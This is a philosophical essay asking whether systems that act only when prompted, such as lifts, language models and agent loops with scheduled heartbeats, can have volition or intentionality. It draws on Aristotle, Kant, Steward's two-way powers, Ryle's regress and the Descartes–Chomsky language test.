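# Volition and intentionality in systems that act only when prompted

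## What it means to act only when prompted

Volition is the exercise of a will: deciding, trying, or setting oneself to act. Intentionality is the property of being about something, as a belief can be about the weather. Philosophers usually discuss both with a wakeful adult in mind, who pursues her own projects without waiting for a cue. Many other things act only when prompted. A lift stays at its floor until a passenger presses a button. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, computes nothing for a user until the user sends it text. People with auto-activation deficit, a syndrome that usually follows damage to structures deep in the brain, no longer start actions or thoughts on their own but respond when someone addresses them.

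A prompt is an event outside a system that sets it going, such as a question, an order, a touch, or a text sent to a language model. An inert system produces no behaviour, and perhaps no internal activity either, until a prompt reaches it. The amount of internal activity varies between systems. A silent patient has a living brain, and a lift's control circuit keeps checking its buttons while the cabin stands still, but the numbers that make up a language model sit in storage. Whether an inert system can will anything is a separate question from whether its states can be about anything, though the vocabulary makes the two easy to confuse.

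### Intentionality, intentional action and volition

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and it has no special link with doing things on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains the term, which comes from the Latin *tendere*, by picturing the mind as a bow whose arrows can be aimed at different targets. Franz Brentano, who brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874, thought that all mental states have intentionality and that nothing else does. Beliefs, hopes, love and hatred are all about something, even if it doesn't exist, since one can admire Sherlock Holmes. An intention to post a letter has intentionality because it is about posting a letter, but so does the memory of having posted it. Speaks (2007) points out in *Intentionality* that intentions are no more essential to intentionality than beliefs or judgements are.

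An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, for a reason she has. In a stock example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, a person intentionally turns on a light and so alerts a burglar. Alerting the burglar is also something she does, but not intentionally. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject under three heads: the expression of an intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention in acting. Most philosophers of action now explain all three through a mental state of intending, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009). They do so largely because of what Donald Davidson called pure intending, in which someone intends to do something but has taken no steps of any kind toward it. For example, she may intend to write a book review but not yet have opened the book. Philosophers who follow Anscombe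 reply that her action is already in progress, if only barely. The dispute bears on systems that are inert until prompted, because if pure intending exists, a thing can have an intention while doing nothing.

Volition has the least settled definition. Ginet (2005), in *Volition*, contrasts pushing a door open with the jerk of a leg after a tap below the kneecap. A limb exerts force in both cases, but the person makes it do so only when pushing the door. Ginet calls the mental act of trying by which she does this volition. A volition in his sense concerns only the present moment. He compares it to steering with a wheel rather than pressing buttons that set off preset movements. When something in the mind sets off a practised sequence, he counts the volition as part of the sequence, not its trigger. He also distinguishes volition from intending. A woman who is sure that her arm is paralysed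 may try to use it just to find out what a fruitless effort is like. If she is wrong about the paralysis, she exerts the arm voluntarily but not intentionally.

Other philosophers reject different parts of this account. According to Ginet's survey, Alvin Goldman identified volition with a kind of desire, and Wilfrid Sellars with a decision or a present intention to act. Lawrence Davis considered it a process below the level of consciousness. Frederick Adams and Alfred Mele argued that intention, trying and feedback together fill the main roles philosophers had assigned to volition. Timothy O'Connor holds that the person herself causes the action, rather than any event in her mind.

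A mental state can be about something without involving the will. A regret, for example, is about something, but nobody wills anything by having it. Will without aboutness is harder to imagine. On Ginet's account, every volition is a volition to exert some force with some part of the body, so it has a content, and a creature whose states were about nothing could not have one. Anyone who accepts that account and doubts that a system's states are about anything must therefore doubt that it can will, but doubting that it can will is not by itself a reason to deny that its states are about things.

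Something can have aboutness without having a mind. The needle of a car's fuel gauge, for example, is about the amount of petrol in the tank, but the gauge has no thoughts. Speaks sets out the usual explanation, that the gauge has derived intentionality, which means its aboutness depends on the minds of the people who make and read such instruments. Original intentionality is aboutness that one cannot explain by the aboutness of something else, and defenders of Brentano can say that only mental states have it. Speaks reports wide but far from universal agreement that the meaning of words also derives from the minds of speakers. When a language model produces the sentence "your table is booked for eight", one can therefore ask whether the sentence has only the meaning that English speakers give it, or whether some state of the model is itself about the table.

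Another distinction is between occurrent and dispositional belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, though the thought rarely crosses his mind. He has the belief occurrently while he is thinking it and dispositionally the rest of the time, including when he is asleep. To ascribe a disposition is to claim that something would happen in suitable conditions, so the claim can be true when nothing relevant is happening, provided that there are such conditions. A system with no internal activity between prompts has no occurrent thoughts between prompts, but it might still have dispositional beliefs.

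### Start, content and goal

The phrase "acts only when prompted" is ambiguous. A system may depend on a prompt for when it acts (prompted start), what it does (prompted content) or what it is trying to achieve (prompted goal). Examples of prompts include a passenger pressing a lift's call button on the fourth floor, and a manager asking first her secretary and then a chat model to book a table for two at eight.

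The lift starts only when someone presses the button. The button determines the floor and the engineers' design determines the rest, so the lift cannot choose the third floor instead. The goal belongs to the passenger, who wants to go down, and to the builders, who wanted a machine that would take her. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) draw this distinction by comparing an electric door with a human being. Both interact with their surroundings, they write, but only the human has real control over how.

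A secretary who books a restaurant only because her manager asked is also prompted to act, but the request determines only part of what she does. She decides whether to telephone or book online, and if the restaurant is full she tries the one across the street. She adopts the manager's goal because of ends she already had, such as doing her job well or keeping it. She can also decline, or mention that the manager has a train at half past seven.

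The chat model depends on a request to start as completely as the lift depends on its button, but the same request can produce different replies, because the content also depends on the model's training and on chance. The reply may be a question about which part of town the manager prefers. People disagree about the goal. In *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that the people who operate present AI agents mostly specify the goals, and that the systems can choose only sub-goals and plans. They add that nothing in the general idea of agency requires this, since humans and other animals form and revise their final goals too. Developers train chat models to be helpful, and one can liken the resulting tendency either to the secretary's wish to do her job or to the lift's wiring.

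A system can depend on others in one respect without depending on them in the rest. Chai and Railton mention a robotic vacuum cleaner that periodically starts itself to check for dust, although its makers chose its goal. A dinner guest may speak only after the host asks for her opinion, but the opinion may be entirely her own. So an argument from "it never starts anything" to "it has no goals of its own" needs a further premise.

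### How a language model runs

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with a text. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed until someone trains the model again. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) go through the procedure using GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. OpenAI has disclosed much less about GPT-3's successors, though Barandiaran and Almendros judge that the basic architecture has not changed.

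A call is one request to the model for a reply. The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 50,257. It converts each token into a list of 12,288 numbers, which place it close to tokens with related uses, and adds a signature for the token's position in the text. The resulting table of numbers passes through 96 blocks one after another. Each block computes how much every token bears on the others and then transforms the table further, using the weights at every step. Out of the last block comes a score *s* for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

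p(next token = *i* | context) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

The context is all the text so far, including the prompt. *T* is a setting called temperature, and raising it makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. Suppose the text ends with "a table for", and the formula gives "two" a probability of 0.7 and "four" a probability of 0.1. The program picks one token at random according to these probabilities, often after discarding all but the most likely candidates. It appends the token and repeats the computation on the longer text until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply or reaches a length limit.

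In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for the kind of reasoning that concludes a system cannot have thoughts or aims because it only predicts the next token. They argue that even a complete mathematical description of the network would not explain why it behaves as it does in a specific context, and that the philosophical disputes are about the causal mechanisms inside it. They also deny that performance alone reveals how a system produced it, so fluent replies do not settle the question either.

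Between calls, the weights persist, unchanged by anything in the conversation. The application stores the transcript and supplies it again with the next message. It may also keep some of the intermediate numbers for a while to save time, but it could recompute them from the text. Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that the architecture has no internal state and no memory, and they suggest checking this by asking the model to think of a number and keep it secret. When the next message arrives, no hidden place holds the number, unless the system wrote it into some text that comes back with the transcript. Nothing runs for that conversation between messages, and the length of the pause makes no difference to the computation unless the application adds the date. The same weights may meanwhile be serving thousands of other people, so the hardware is seldom idle even when a given conversation is.

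### Agent loops and scheduled wake-ups

A model on its own can only write about booking a table. To let it book one, developers place it in an agent loop, a program that passes the model's output to other software and feeds the results back. Given the manager's request, the model produces a line of text, in an agreed format, that stands for a search of nearby restaurants. The program runs the search, adds the results to the transcript and calls the model again. The model may then produce a completed reservation form, and if the restaurant's website returns an error, the program adds that to the transcript too. The cycle continues until the model produces a final answer instead of another command, or until the program reaches a limit on time or cost.

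Chai and Railton explain the appeal of such systems by comparing them to a driverless taxi, which would be of little use if the rider had to specify every action on the way. The important change for prompting is that one human message can set off dozens of calls. Each call still needs text to start, but that text now includes the results of what the model produced earlier. The manager's message triggers the first call, and each call leads to the next until the loop ends and the system is inert again.

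With a scheduled wake-up, a model can act without a new human message. OpenClaw, a program that runs language models as standing assistants, has a feature called a heartbeat, which its 2026 documentation describes as "periodic agent turns in the main session". By default, one occurs every thirty minutes, and the user can write a checklist in advance for the model to work from. The AI company Nous Research has a similar feature in its Hermes agent. The sample instruction in its *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* is to check a software deployment every ten minutes and report meaningful changes. When the interval has passed and the conversation is idle, the program inserts the instruction as an ordinary user message, with the earlier conversation still in the context. Hermes also has an older kind of timer, cron, which opens a new session each time, so the model works without the earlier conversation.

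The model thus receives a timer's message in the same form as a person's. Nobody has to act at that moment for the model to start, although somebody chose the interval beforehand and the goal still comes from whoever wrote the instruction. Such a system starts itself if the timer counts as part of it, but if the system is only the model, the timer prompts it every half hour. How models behave when left running without a task is a separate, empirical question.

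### The questions at issue

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, philosophers widely agree that agency involves initiation by the agent, but they disagree about what initiation is. Some hold that an agent initiates an action when her own desires, beliefs or intentions cause it. On this view, the secretary initiates the booking even though the manager asked for it. Others hold that agency has its source in a power to begin an action spontaneously, perhaps for no reason and without prior intent, and that mental causes cannot account for this power. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Agency* reports that Kieran Setiya questions whether agency requires initiation. He argues that guiding an action can be enough for intentional agency, even if the agent did not initiate it.

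Can a system at rest have thoughts about things? Harry keeps his opinion of plaid ties while he sleeps, but he has a living brain and has had the thought before. Stored weights are inactive between calls, though they are disposed to produce suitable sentences when given text. Philosophers who define belief by dispositions to behave will look for such dispositions in the weights, while those who require an inner representation will look for one. Both must still say whether any aboutness they find is original or derived.

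Enactivists think a body matters because they hold that mind and agency arise from what a living system does to keep itself going. On their view, no timer or loop could supply what a language model lacks. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil deliberately leave life and consciousness out of their conditions for agency. They ask whether a system's actions relate back to what it has experienced and learned as an individual. The language models of 2024 did not meet their standard, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil thought a suitably built artificial system might.

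## The view that a will must start its own acts

Philosophers who trace agency to a power to begin things argue that systems that act only when prompted have no will. They hold that to will something is to start it, and that a thing that moves only when something else sets it going starts nothing, whatever it does once it is running. The argument is very old, and later defenders have tried to say more exactly what starting something involves.

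### Self-movers and lifeless matter

In the eighth book of *Physics*, Aristotle sorts moving things by the source of their motion. An animal walks by itself, whereas a stone thrown upwards gets its motion from the thrower. Fire is harder to classify because it rises without being pushed. Aristotle denies that it moves itself, and one of his reasons recurs throughout the later debate: anything that can make itself walk can also make itself not walk. If fire had that sort of control, it could go down as well as up, but it only rises. He therefore says that fire has a tendency to undergo a certain motion, which it does as soon as nothing prevents it. Similarly, a roof falls when someone removes the pillar supporting it, but it doesn't move itself. He concludes that only living things move themselves.

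Immanuel Kant drew a similar contrast in his physics. His second law of mechanics, in *Metaphysical Foundations of Natural Science* (1786), is that every change in matter has an external cause. By calling matter inert, he means only that it is lifeless. A living substance, in his view, can bring itself to act from an inner source. He holds that the only such source we know of is desire, along with the feelings, appetite and will that depend on it, and that the only inner activity we know of is thought. We perceive neither desire nor thought through the outer senses, so he concludes that neither belongs to matter as such.

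Kant calls a body inert if it doesn't change its own state, so a body drifting through empty space is as inert as a rock in a field. By the same standard, an agent loop that runs all night is as inert as a model in storage if each call follows from the one before. But Kant's law covers all matter, including brains. He says that if we explain a change in a material thing by life, we have to look for the cause in another substance, distinct from matter although bound up with it. His law therefore gives no reason to treat a brain and a computer differently, unless one also accepts that the brain is bound up with such a substance and the computer isn't.

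Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Kant, applied the contrast to causes in general. In *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788), he argues that only a being with active power can be a cause in the strict sense. He regards matter as passive. He argues that laws of nature are rules, and that nothing happens until something acts according to them, just as the rules of navigation never navigated a ship. He also holds that the power to produce an effect implies the power not to produce it, and he cannot conceive how a being without a will could direct its power either way.

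Reid accepts that motives can influence a willed act. He likens a motive to advice, which leaves a person to decide whether to follow it. A manager's request could therefore prompt her secretary to make a booking without being the booking's cause in the strict sense. The secretary would be the cause, provided she had power over whether to make it.

### Settling what was still open

Helen Steward defends a modern version of the argument in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012). Her target is determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature leave only one possible future. The core of the argument has four steps:

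1. To act is to settle something at the time of acting, such as whether one's leg moves now.
2. Nobody can settle what earlier events have already settled.
3. If determinism is true, earlier events have already settled everything.
4. So if determinism is true, nobody acts.

Steward is confident that animals do act, and she concludes that determinism is false.

A woman in a chair can stand up now or stay put, and the world goes differently depending on which she does. Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, holds that an animal settles matters like this throughout its waking life, mostly without deciding anything consciously. According to Philosophy Now, she thinks other defenders of free will have concentrated too much on choosing, and she extends settling even to insects and spiders. Most of the dispute is about her further claim that if earlier causes made an action inevitable,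 they would leave the agent nothing to settle when the time came, and the agent's doings would be "a mere part of the maelstrom of mere happenings".

On this account, an agent needs a two-way power. Steward defines this as a power that an agent can either exercise or not exercise at a given moment, with all prior conditions held fixed. She contrasts it with water's power to dissolve copper sulphate, which is one-way because the water must dissolve it once the conditions for dissolving are in place.

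In *Agency and Two-way Powers*, Alvarez (2013) uses the same idea to characterise human agency, and traces it to Aristotle, who thought that anyone with the power to do something also has the power not to do it. A person with working ears who is close enough to a noise will hear it, so hearing is a one-way power. A person who knows how to cook omelettes, and who has eggs and a pan, may still not cook one, so cooking is a two-way power. Alvarez distinguishes the ability, which is internal to the cook, from the opportunity, which is external. She explains why a two-way power can't be a pair of one-way powers. If the ability to cook and the ability not to cook each operated whenever conditions allowed, the cook would do both at once.

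In *Personal Agency* (2008), E. J. Lowe locates the two-way power in the will itself. A person can will to raise her arm or refrain from willing it. When she wills it, nothing causes her to, although she may have good reasons.

Kim Frost questions whether the idea of a two-way power is coherent. Such a power looks like an ordinary one-way power if one description covers everything it is a power to do, and like two one-way powers under a shared name if no single description does. Steward replies that the "ways" are ways in which events might proceed, not two kinds of exercise. The power to sing is exercised only in singing, and it is two-way because someone with a chance to sing may or may not do so.

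On all these accounts, the opportunity to act may come from outside. A question gives a dinner guest the chance to state her opinion, and a two-way power lets her state it or keep it to herself. Being prompted therefore does not by itself violate the requirement that an agent settle something.

### A language model with its seed fixed

When a program picks a model's next token at random, it normally uses a pseudorandom generator. This is an arithmetical procedure that turns a starting number, called the seed, into a series of numbers that looks random. The same seed always gives the same series. Take the earlier example of "a table for", where "two" had a probability of 0.7 and "four" 0.1. The generator supplies a number between 0 and 1. The program might then pick "two" if the number is below 0.7, "four" if it is at least 0.7 but below 0.8, and some other token otherwise. If the seed leads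 to 0.73, the program picks "four", and it will do so every time it runs with that seed. The same holds for each later token, so the whole reply *y* is a function of the weights *w*, the input *x* and the seed *s*:

*y* = *f*(*w*, *x*, *s*)

When a model's weights, prompt and random seed are fixed, it can give only one reply. Steward's definition of a two-way power requires two possible continuations with every prior condition fixed, so by that definition the model has only a one-way power, as water does.

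On real machines, output can also vary for reasons this equation leaves out. Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues (2025), in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, trace variation in the output of leading models to how computers round numbers and to the arbitrary order in which parallel hardware runs its steps. Rounding makes the order of a sum matter. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 gives 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010. A tiny discrepancy of this sort can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and the rest of the reply may then diverge. Karelin and colleagues connect this variation with artificial life and the problem of meaning, but it doesn't give the model a two-way power. The order in which the processors finish is one more prior condition, and *f* would need to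 include it.

Engineers could replace the generator with a device that detects radioactive decay. If decay is as random as physicists generally believe, nothing beforehand would determine the reply. In 2012 Steward thought that even a piece of radium had a two-way power to emit a particle or not, but she withdrew the claim in 2020. Water has the power at noon to dissolve salt at noon, because anyone who added salt then would see it dissolve. But nobody can get radium to emit a particle at noon, and if it does emit one then, the timing does not depend on the radium's state at that moment. She still allows that the emission settles something, though not through a two-way power. In that sense, a model with a decay-driven sampler would settle whether the table is for two or four.

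Whether the sampler counts as part of the model makes little difference to whether the model has two-way powers. If it does, the seed settles the model's reply in advance, and if it doesn't, the model supplies only probabilities and something else picks the word. Beckers (2026) takes up a related question in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. He argues that an existing method for working out what a model would have written if the prompt had been different does not interpret language models literally, because it assumes that one can change how the sampling process works and still have the same model.

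Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, also denies that variation between runs amounts to choice, but for different reasons. He argues that moral responsibility requires an agent who can take on commitments. Such an agent needs states that mean something to it, and must be able to regard its actions as its own. Random selection gives a model neither. It explains why the same prompt can yield different replies, but it doesn't make any of them a reply the model has endorsed. Keshet says the same of models that generate several chains of reasoning and select one, because they typically select by likelihood, consistency or a score that someone else has defined.

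Keshet's argument gives little support to the view that a will must start its own acts. He says that free will doesn't depend on indeterminism, and a deterministic system that recognised reasons and owned its actions would meet his conditions even if it always waited for a request. His case against language models rests mainly on the claim that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what they produce. Millière and Buckner's warning about the Re-description Fallacy applies here, since a process that can be described statistically might also be a way of responding to reasons. Keshet adds that a model may assert in one context that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. Such inconsistency would be better evidence, but he offers it as an illustration and reports no experiment.

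### Whether a refusal shows a power to refrain

A two-way power is the power either to act or to refrain. Fire can burn, but it can't refrain from burning. A chat model, unlike a lift, sometimes replies that it won't help with a request. If refusing is a way of refraining, the model seems to have the ability to refrain that fire lacks.

Not doing something can be an exercise of agency. Alvarez mentions a person who deliberately doesn't greet an acquaintance, to show disapproval, and an ambassador who prevents an incident by keeping quiet when provoked. Both omissions come from a decision about whether to act. She is less sure about someone who simply forgets to do something. Similarly, Kant says a living thing can be inert in a positive sense by making an effort to stay as it is, but this requires the thought of another state that it doesn't want to be in, and a jammed door has no such thought.

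Unlike the ambassador's silence, a model's refusal is a piece of text, which the model computes in the same way as a helpful answer. The surrounding program runs the model whenever a request arrives, and the model cannot remain idle. Even an empty reply would result from a completed computation. On Steward's account, the alternative to exercising a power is not exercising it. A refusal is not an alternative in this sense, because it also exercises the power to produce text. With the weights, input and seed fixed, the model also could not have complied instead of refusing.

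Suppose a developer runs a borderline request 100 times with different seeds, and the model refuses 93 times and complies 7 times. This would show that the model has a general capacity for both, as most people have a general ability to stand and to sit. But Steward requires the power to do either at a particular moment, given conditions exactly as they are, and no set of runs with different seeds could establish that.

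The same difficulty arises for people, though. Nobody can return a secretary to the exact state she was in before she declined a request and ask her again. Her refusal fits a one-way power as well as a two-way one. Steward credits her with a two-way power because of the general argument about settling and a widely shared intuition that what we do is up to us, neither of which depends on her having refused. Refusals are therefore poor evidence of a two-way power in anyone, and a language model is unusual only because engineers can come close to recreating the state it was in before it refused.

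Refusals may be better evidence of something weaker, which is sensitivity to reasons. The secretary who won't book a table for eight o'clock because her manager has a train at half past seven would book it if the train left at ten. A researcher could look for the same pattern in a model by changing the relevant fact and leaving the rest of the request alone. If the model then complied, that would show that its refusal depended on a consideration that counted against the request. This matters to compatibilists, who think that people can act freely even if determinism is true, because many of them look for sensitivity to reasons. It would not matter much to Steward, because a one-way power can also depend on such facts.

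### Animals that seem to start from rest

The simple argument assumes that animals begin their own movements, but Aristotle himself doubted this. He argues that an animal that seems to walk off from rest, with nothing outside it setting it in motion, was never completely at rest. Some part of it is always moving, and the environment may cause that motion. Such motions stir thought or appetite, which then moves the whole animal. He explains how sleepers wake in the same way. He needs this account because he believes that there has always been motion, and if motion could begin in an animal without an outside cause, it could have begun that way in the universe as a whole.

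Later in the book, Aristotle notes that growth and breathing continue in a resting animal, and he attributes them to the surrounding air and the many things that enter the body. He says that animals sleep while they digest their food, then wake up and move when the nourishment spreads through the body, so the movement originally comes from outside them. He allows that animals move themselves from place to place, but adds that they don't strictly originate even this movement.

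Aristotle does not think that anything can move itself in the strictest sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's De Motu Animalium* (2025) explains that he requires the cause of a movement to be distinct from the thing that moves. In an animal, the soul causes the movement and the body moves. In the simplest case, the animal perceives something it desires, its body heats up in response, and this reaction eventually moves the limbs. A painful object would chill the body instead. The first cause in the series is the animal's awareness of the object, not the object itself. Still, a cat that crosses the room because it has seen a fish has responded to a prompt.

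If a will had to start its acts without outside help, no animal would have one on Aristotle's account. His defenders can reply that what matters is what the chain of causes passes through. The causes of a cat's movement pass through its perception and desire, while fire has neither. This reply may be sound, but it gives up the original objection to inert systems. A prompt to a language model also passes through a great deal of processing, which one would have to examine to find out whether any of it resembles perceiving or wanting. Aristotle's theory closely connects desire with what preserves the animal, and the enactivists emphasize a similar connection.

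Steward can reply differently, by distinguishing what an action needs from what makes it inevitable. A lion may never get up without hunger and a scent on the wind, but on her view it could still have stayed where it was, even if everything about that moment had been the same. Experiments on self-started movement can show what happens in a brain before an animal moves, but they cannot test this claim because they cannot hold every prior condition fixed. Other philosophers look for something other than a first beginning. Descartes looked for speech that no stimulus determines, and Frankfurt looked to an agent's guidance of a movement already under way.

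### Ryle's regress

Gilbert Ryle makes a different argument against the will in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He rejects the theory that a bodily movement is voluntary because an inner act, a volition, caused it. He asks whether the volition is itself voluntary. If a man cannot help willing to pull a trigger, it seems absurd to call his pulling it voluntary. If the volition is voluntary, the theory implies that an earlier volition caused it, and an earlier one caused that, without end. Ryle also points out that people never report how many volitions they performed in a given period.

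The regress refutes a strong version of the view that a will must start its own acts. If an act belongs to someone only if she started it by an act of will, and the same rule applies to acts of will, then nobody has ever done anything. The secretary would have to decide to book the table, decide to make that decision, and so on without end. At some point the series must reach something in her that she didn't will, such as a thought that came to her or a request she heard.

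Defenders of volition can stop the regress of volitions in several ways. Ginet replies that a volition is an action by its own nature and needs no further volition to make it one. Lowe replies that we exercise the will directly, without first willing to exercise it. Reid had already answered a similar objection by saying that the person, not another volition, causes a free volition. Alvarez and Steward can avoid the problem because they don't place a volition before every act. Alvarez suggests that a decision not to greet someone may simply consist in not greeting her.

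These replies seem to me adequate against Ryle, but each accepts that a person can act without having first willed to will.

 Once that is granted, the mere fact that something outside her came first no longer shows that the act wasn't hers.

### Prompting or determinism

The argument from settling is stronger than the simple argument, but it isn't about prompts. A robotic vacuum cleaner that starts itself by a deterministic timer fails Steward's test. A dinner guest who speaks only when her host asks her to passes it, if the past left open whether she would answer. A language model with a fixed seed fails because its reply follows from prior conditions, and it would still fail if it ran continuously without prompts. If determinism were true, people would fail too. Steward accepts that consequence and rejects determinism because of it.

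Many philosophers would question her second step instead. A judge settles a case even if her character and her reading of the law made the verdict inevitable, because earlier events ensured that she would settle it that way. Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, argues that Steward needs a stronger case that agency and determinism are incompatible. In her *Response to Kim Frost*, Steward defends their incompatibility against an imagined opponent who accepts two-way powers but thinks them compatible with determinism. For such an opponent, it can be enough that the agent's own wants and judgement select what she does. Kant thought such inner causes were not enough. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), he compares the freedom they provide to that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that keeps turning by itself once wound up.

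Steward's position faces a difficulty about chance. If a woman could either stand up or stay seated, given everything about her and her surroundings, it is hard to see what makes the outcome her doing and not an accident. Steward acknowledges the worry and refers readers to her book for a full answer. Her remarks about radium make the worry more pressing. She denies that radium has a power over when emission occurs, partly because nothing about the radium at that moment explains the timing. A critic can ask what about the woman at that moment explains why she stood up, given that she might equally have stayed seated.

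Part of Steward's answer is that we attribute two-way powers only to living things. She writes that life has brought much that is new into the world and may have brought a new kind of power too, but she presents this as an idea worth exploring and doesn't claim to have proved it. If she is right, a language model lacks a will because it isn't alive and because its replies follow from prior conditions, not because it waits for a prompt.

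## Descartes' language test and freedom from the stimulus

René Descartes looked for evidence of a mind in speech. Anyone can observe whether a person's words suit the occasion, whereas nobody can check whether she could have acted differently under the same prior conditions. The argument he began holds that a speaker has a mind if she speaks aptly and nothing in the situation compels her to say what she says. The linguist Noam Chomsky revived it in the twentieth century, and others now use it to argue against attributing minds to language models.

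### Descartes and Cordemoy

Descartes shared the mechanical philosophers' view that the parts of bodies and the contact between them explain what happens in nature, but he made an exception for the human mind. In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), he imagines a machine that looks and moves like a person and asks how an observer could tell that it was not one. He writes that such a machine could utter words, even words that correspond to what someone does to its body. If someone touched it in one place, it might ask what he wanted, and in another, it might cry that he was hurting it. But it could not arrange its words in different ways to reply sensibly to whatever he said, as even the dullest people can.

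Descartes' imagined machine fails his language test because each touch produces a set phrase, not because it waits to be touched. The test requires good replies, so someone who never started a conversation could pass by answering well when spoken to. In *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, Carchidi (2024) finds a stronger requirement in the same passage. Because Descartes writes of declaring our thoughts to others, Carchidi takes him to mean that the speaker must express a thought of her own volition.

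Géraud de Cordemoy, a follower of Descartes, made the test more demanding in 1668. He wrote that it would be unreasonable for him to deny that other bodies were like him if their signs were unrelated to the state they were in, agreed with the signs he used for his own thoughts, and gave him new ideas related to something already in his mind. He also wanted a long exchange in which their signs and his followed on from each other. Suppose a host remarks that it looks like rain, and a guest says that her grandmother used to forecast it from how her hens behaved. The idea is new to the host but relates to his remark, and no hunger or pain in the guest accounts for it. Cordemoy's conditions allow the host to speak first.

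### Three features of ordinary speech

In *Cartesian Linguistics* (1966), Chomsky drew from these writings what he calls the creative aspect of language use, which everyone shows all day in ordinary speech, such as asking a neighbour to move his car. Carchidi describes three features of it. Ordinary speech is unbounded, since a speaker can produce any number of different sentences. It is free of stimulus control, meaning that her surroundings and the state of her body may elicit what she says but do not determine it. And it is appropriate, in that other people recognise it as fitting and might have said something similar themselves.

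Speech counts as creative in this sense only if it has all three features. A device that strung words together at random would produce unbounded output that was independent of its surroundings, but people would not find it appropriate. A lift's floor announcements are appropriate, but the floor determines each one.

Chomsky treats the features differently from Descartes, who used them to detect a soul. In the 1930s, Alan Turing and other mathematicians showed how a finite set of rules can generate infinitely many results, and Chomsky used their work to explain how a finite brain can make an unlimited number of sentences available to a speaker. He did not claim to explain how the speaker chooses one that suits the moment. He thinks this choice is neither determined nor random, and that it may always remain a mystery.

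### Chomsky's objection to Skinner

Chomsky developed the idea of freedom from the stimulus in an argument with B. F. Skinner, a psychologist who hoped to explain speech with the methods he had used on rats. In a typical experiment, a rat in a box receives a food pellet if it presses a bar while a light is flashing. In time it presses the bar only when the light flashes. The experimenter can tell whether the light is flashing without looking at what the rat does, so he can test whether the light controls the pressing.

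Skinner's *Verbal Behavior* (1957) sorts utterances by what controls them (summarized in B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014). A speaker may name an object in front of her, repeat a word she has heard, or respond to other words. When she says something in new conditions, Skinner calls this extension and explains it by the same processes that lead an animal to respond to a light slightly different from the one it was trained on.

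In *A Review of B. F. Skinner's Verbal Behavior*, Chomsky (1959) first examined the word "stimulus". He argued that if it covers every physical event to which an animal could react, nobody has shown that behaviour follows laws. If it covers only events lawfully connected with a response, behaviour is lawful by definition, but most of what animals do no longer counts as behaviour. Chomsky accused Skinner of using the narrow sense when he wanted rigour and a vague one when he wanted to cover speech.

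His best-known example is a visitor who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner explained the remark by subtle properties of the painting. But the visitor might have said that it was hanging too low, that it clashed with the wallpaper, or that it reminded her of last summer's camping trip. For each remark, Skinner could name another property that controlled it. Chomsky objected that "we identify the stimulus when we hear the response." Such an explanation fits any remark, so it doesn't help anyone predict what the visitor will say. Chomsky added that he had often used the words "Eisenhower" and "Moscow", although neither the man nor the city had ever been a stimulus for him.

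The objection defeats explanations that name a stimulus only after the response, but it does not show that speech has no cause, and Chomsky did not claim in 1959 that it did. He wrote that Skinner had left out important factors that were "no doubt, amenable to scientific study", and he expected many of them to lie in the speaker. Skinner could also appeal to more than the painting, because he thought a speaker's history of rewards shaped her response. A visitor who says "Dutch" may once have pleased a teacher by saying it. Chomsky replied that anyone who has only the record of inputs and responses will try to express the response as a function of past inputs, so mentioning the history merely states the problem.

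### Productivity without creativity

In 2026 an anonymous preprint, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, applied the argument to current language models. The manuscript is marked as under peer review, and its argument and some of its wording closely resemble Carchidi's. The title comes from Chomsky's summary of Descartes, which says that a machine can be impelled to act but not inclined, while human beings are often inclined but not impelled. A person who is inclined to answer a question has some reason or wish to answer it but does not have to.

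The preprint's main distinction is between productivity and creativity. Productivity is the power to make new structures by combining given elements according to a system or set of rules. Creativity is the use of that power in ways that suit the situation although no identifiable stimulus fixes them. The author thinks that people mistake gains in productivity for gains in creativity. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points in a plane. The author accepts the result but counts it as productivity, since the model produced it in response to inputs. One can set out the reasoning in four steps:

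1. Human speech suits the situation, but no stimulus that we can identify independently fixes it.
2. A language model produces an output whenever it receives an input, unless someone has programmed it otherwise, and never without one.
3. The input is a stimulus that we can identify independently, and it controls the output.
4. So a language model's use of words is not creative, however good the words are.

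*‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* admits that many replies from chat models suit the situation, but calls this functional appropriateness, meaning that developers have shaped the output until people find it useful. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar examination, where GPT-3.5 had scored in the bottom tenth. On the paper's account, GPT-4 works better by human standards but relates to its inputs in the same way. Carchidi similarly argues that because developers have to train a raw model to suit its users, it cannot use language appropriately by itself.

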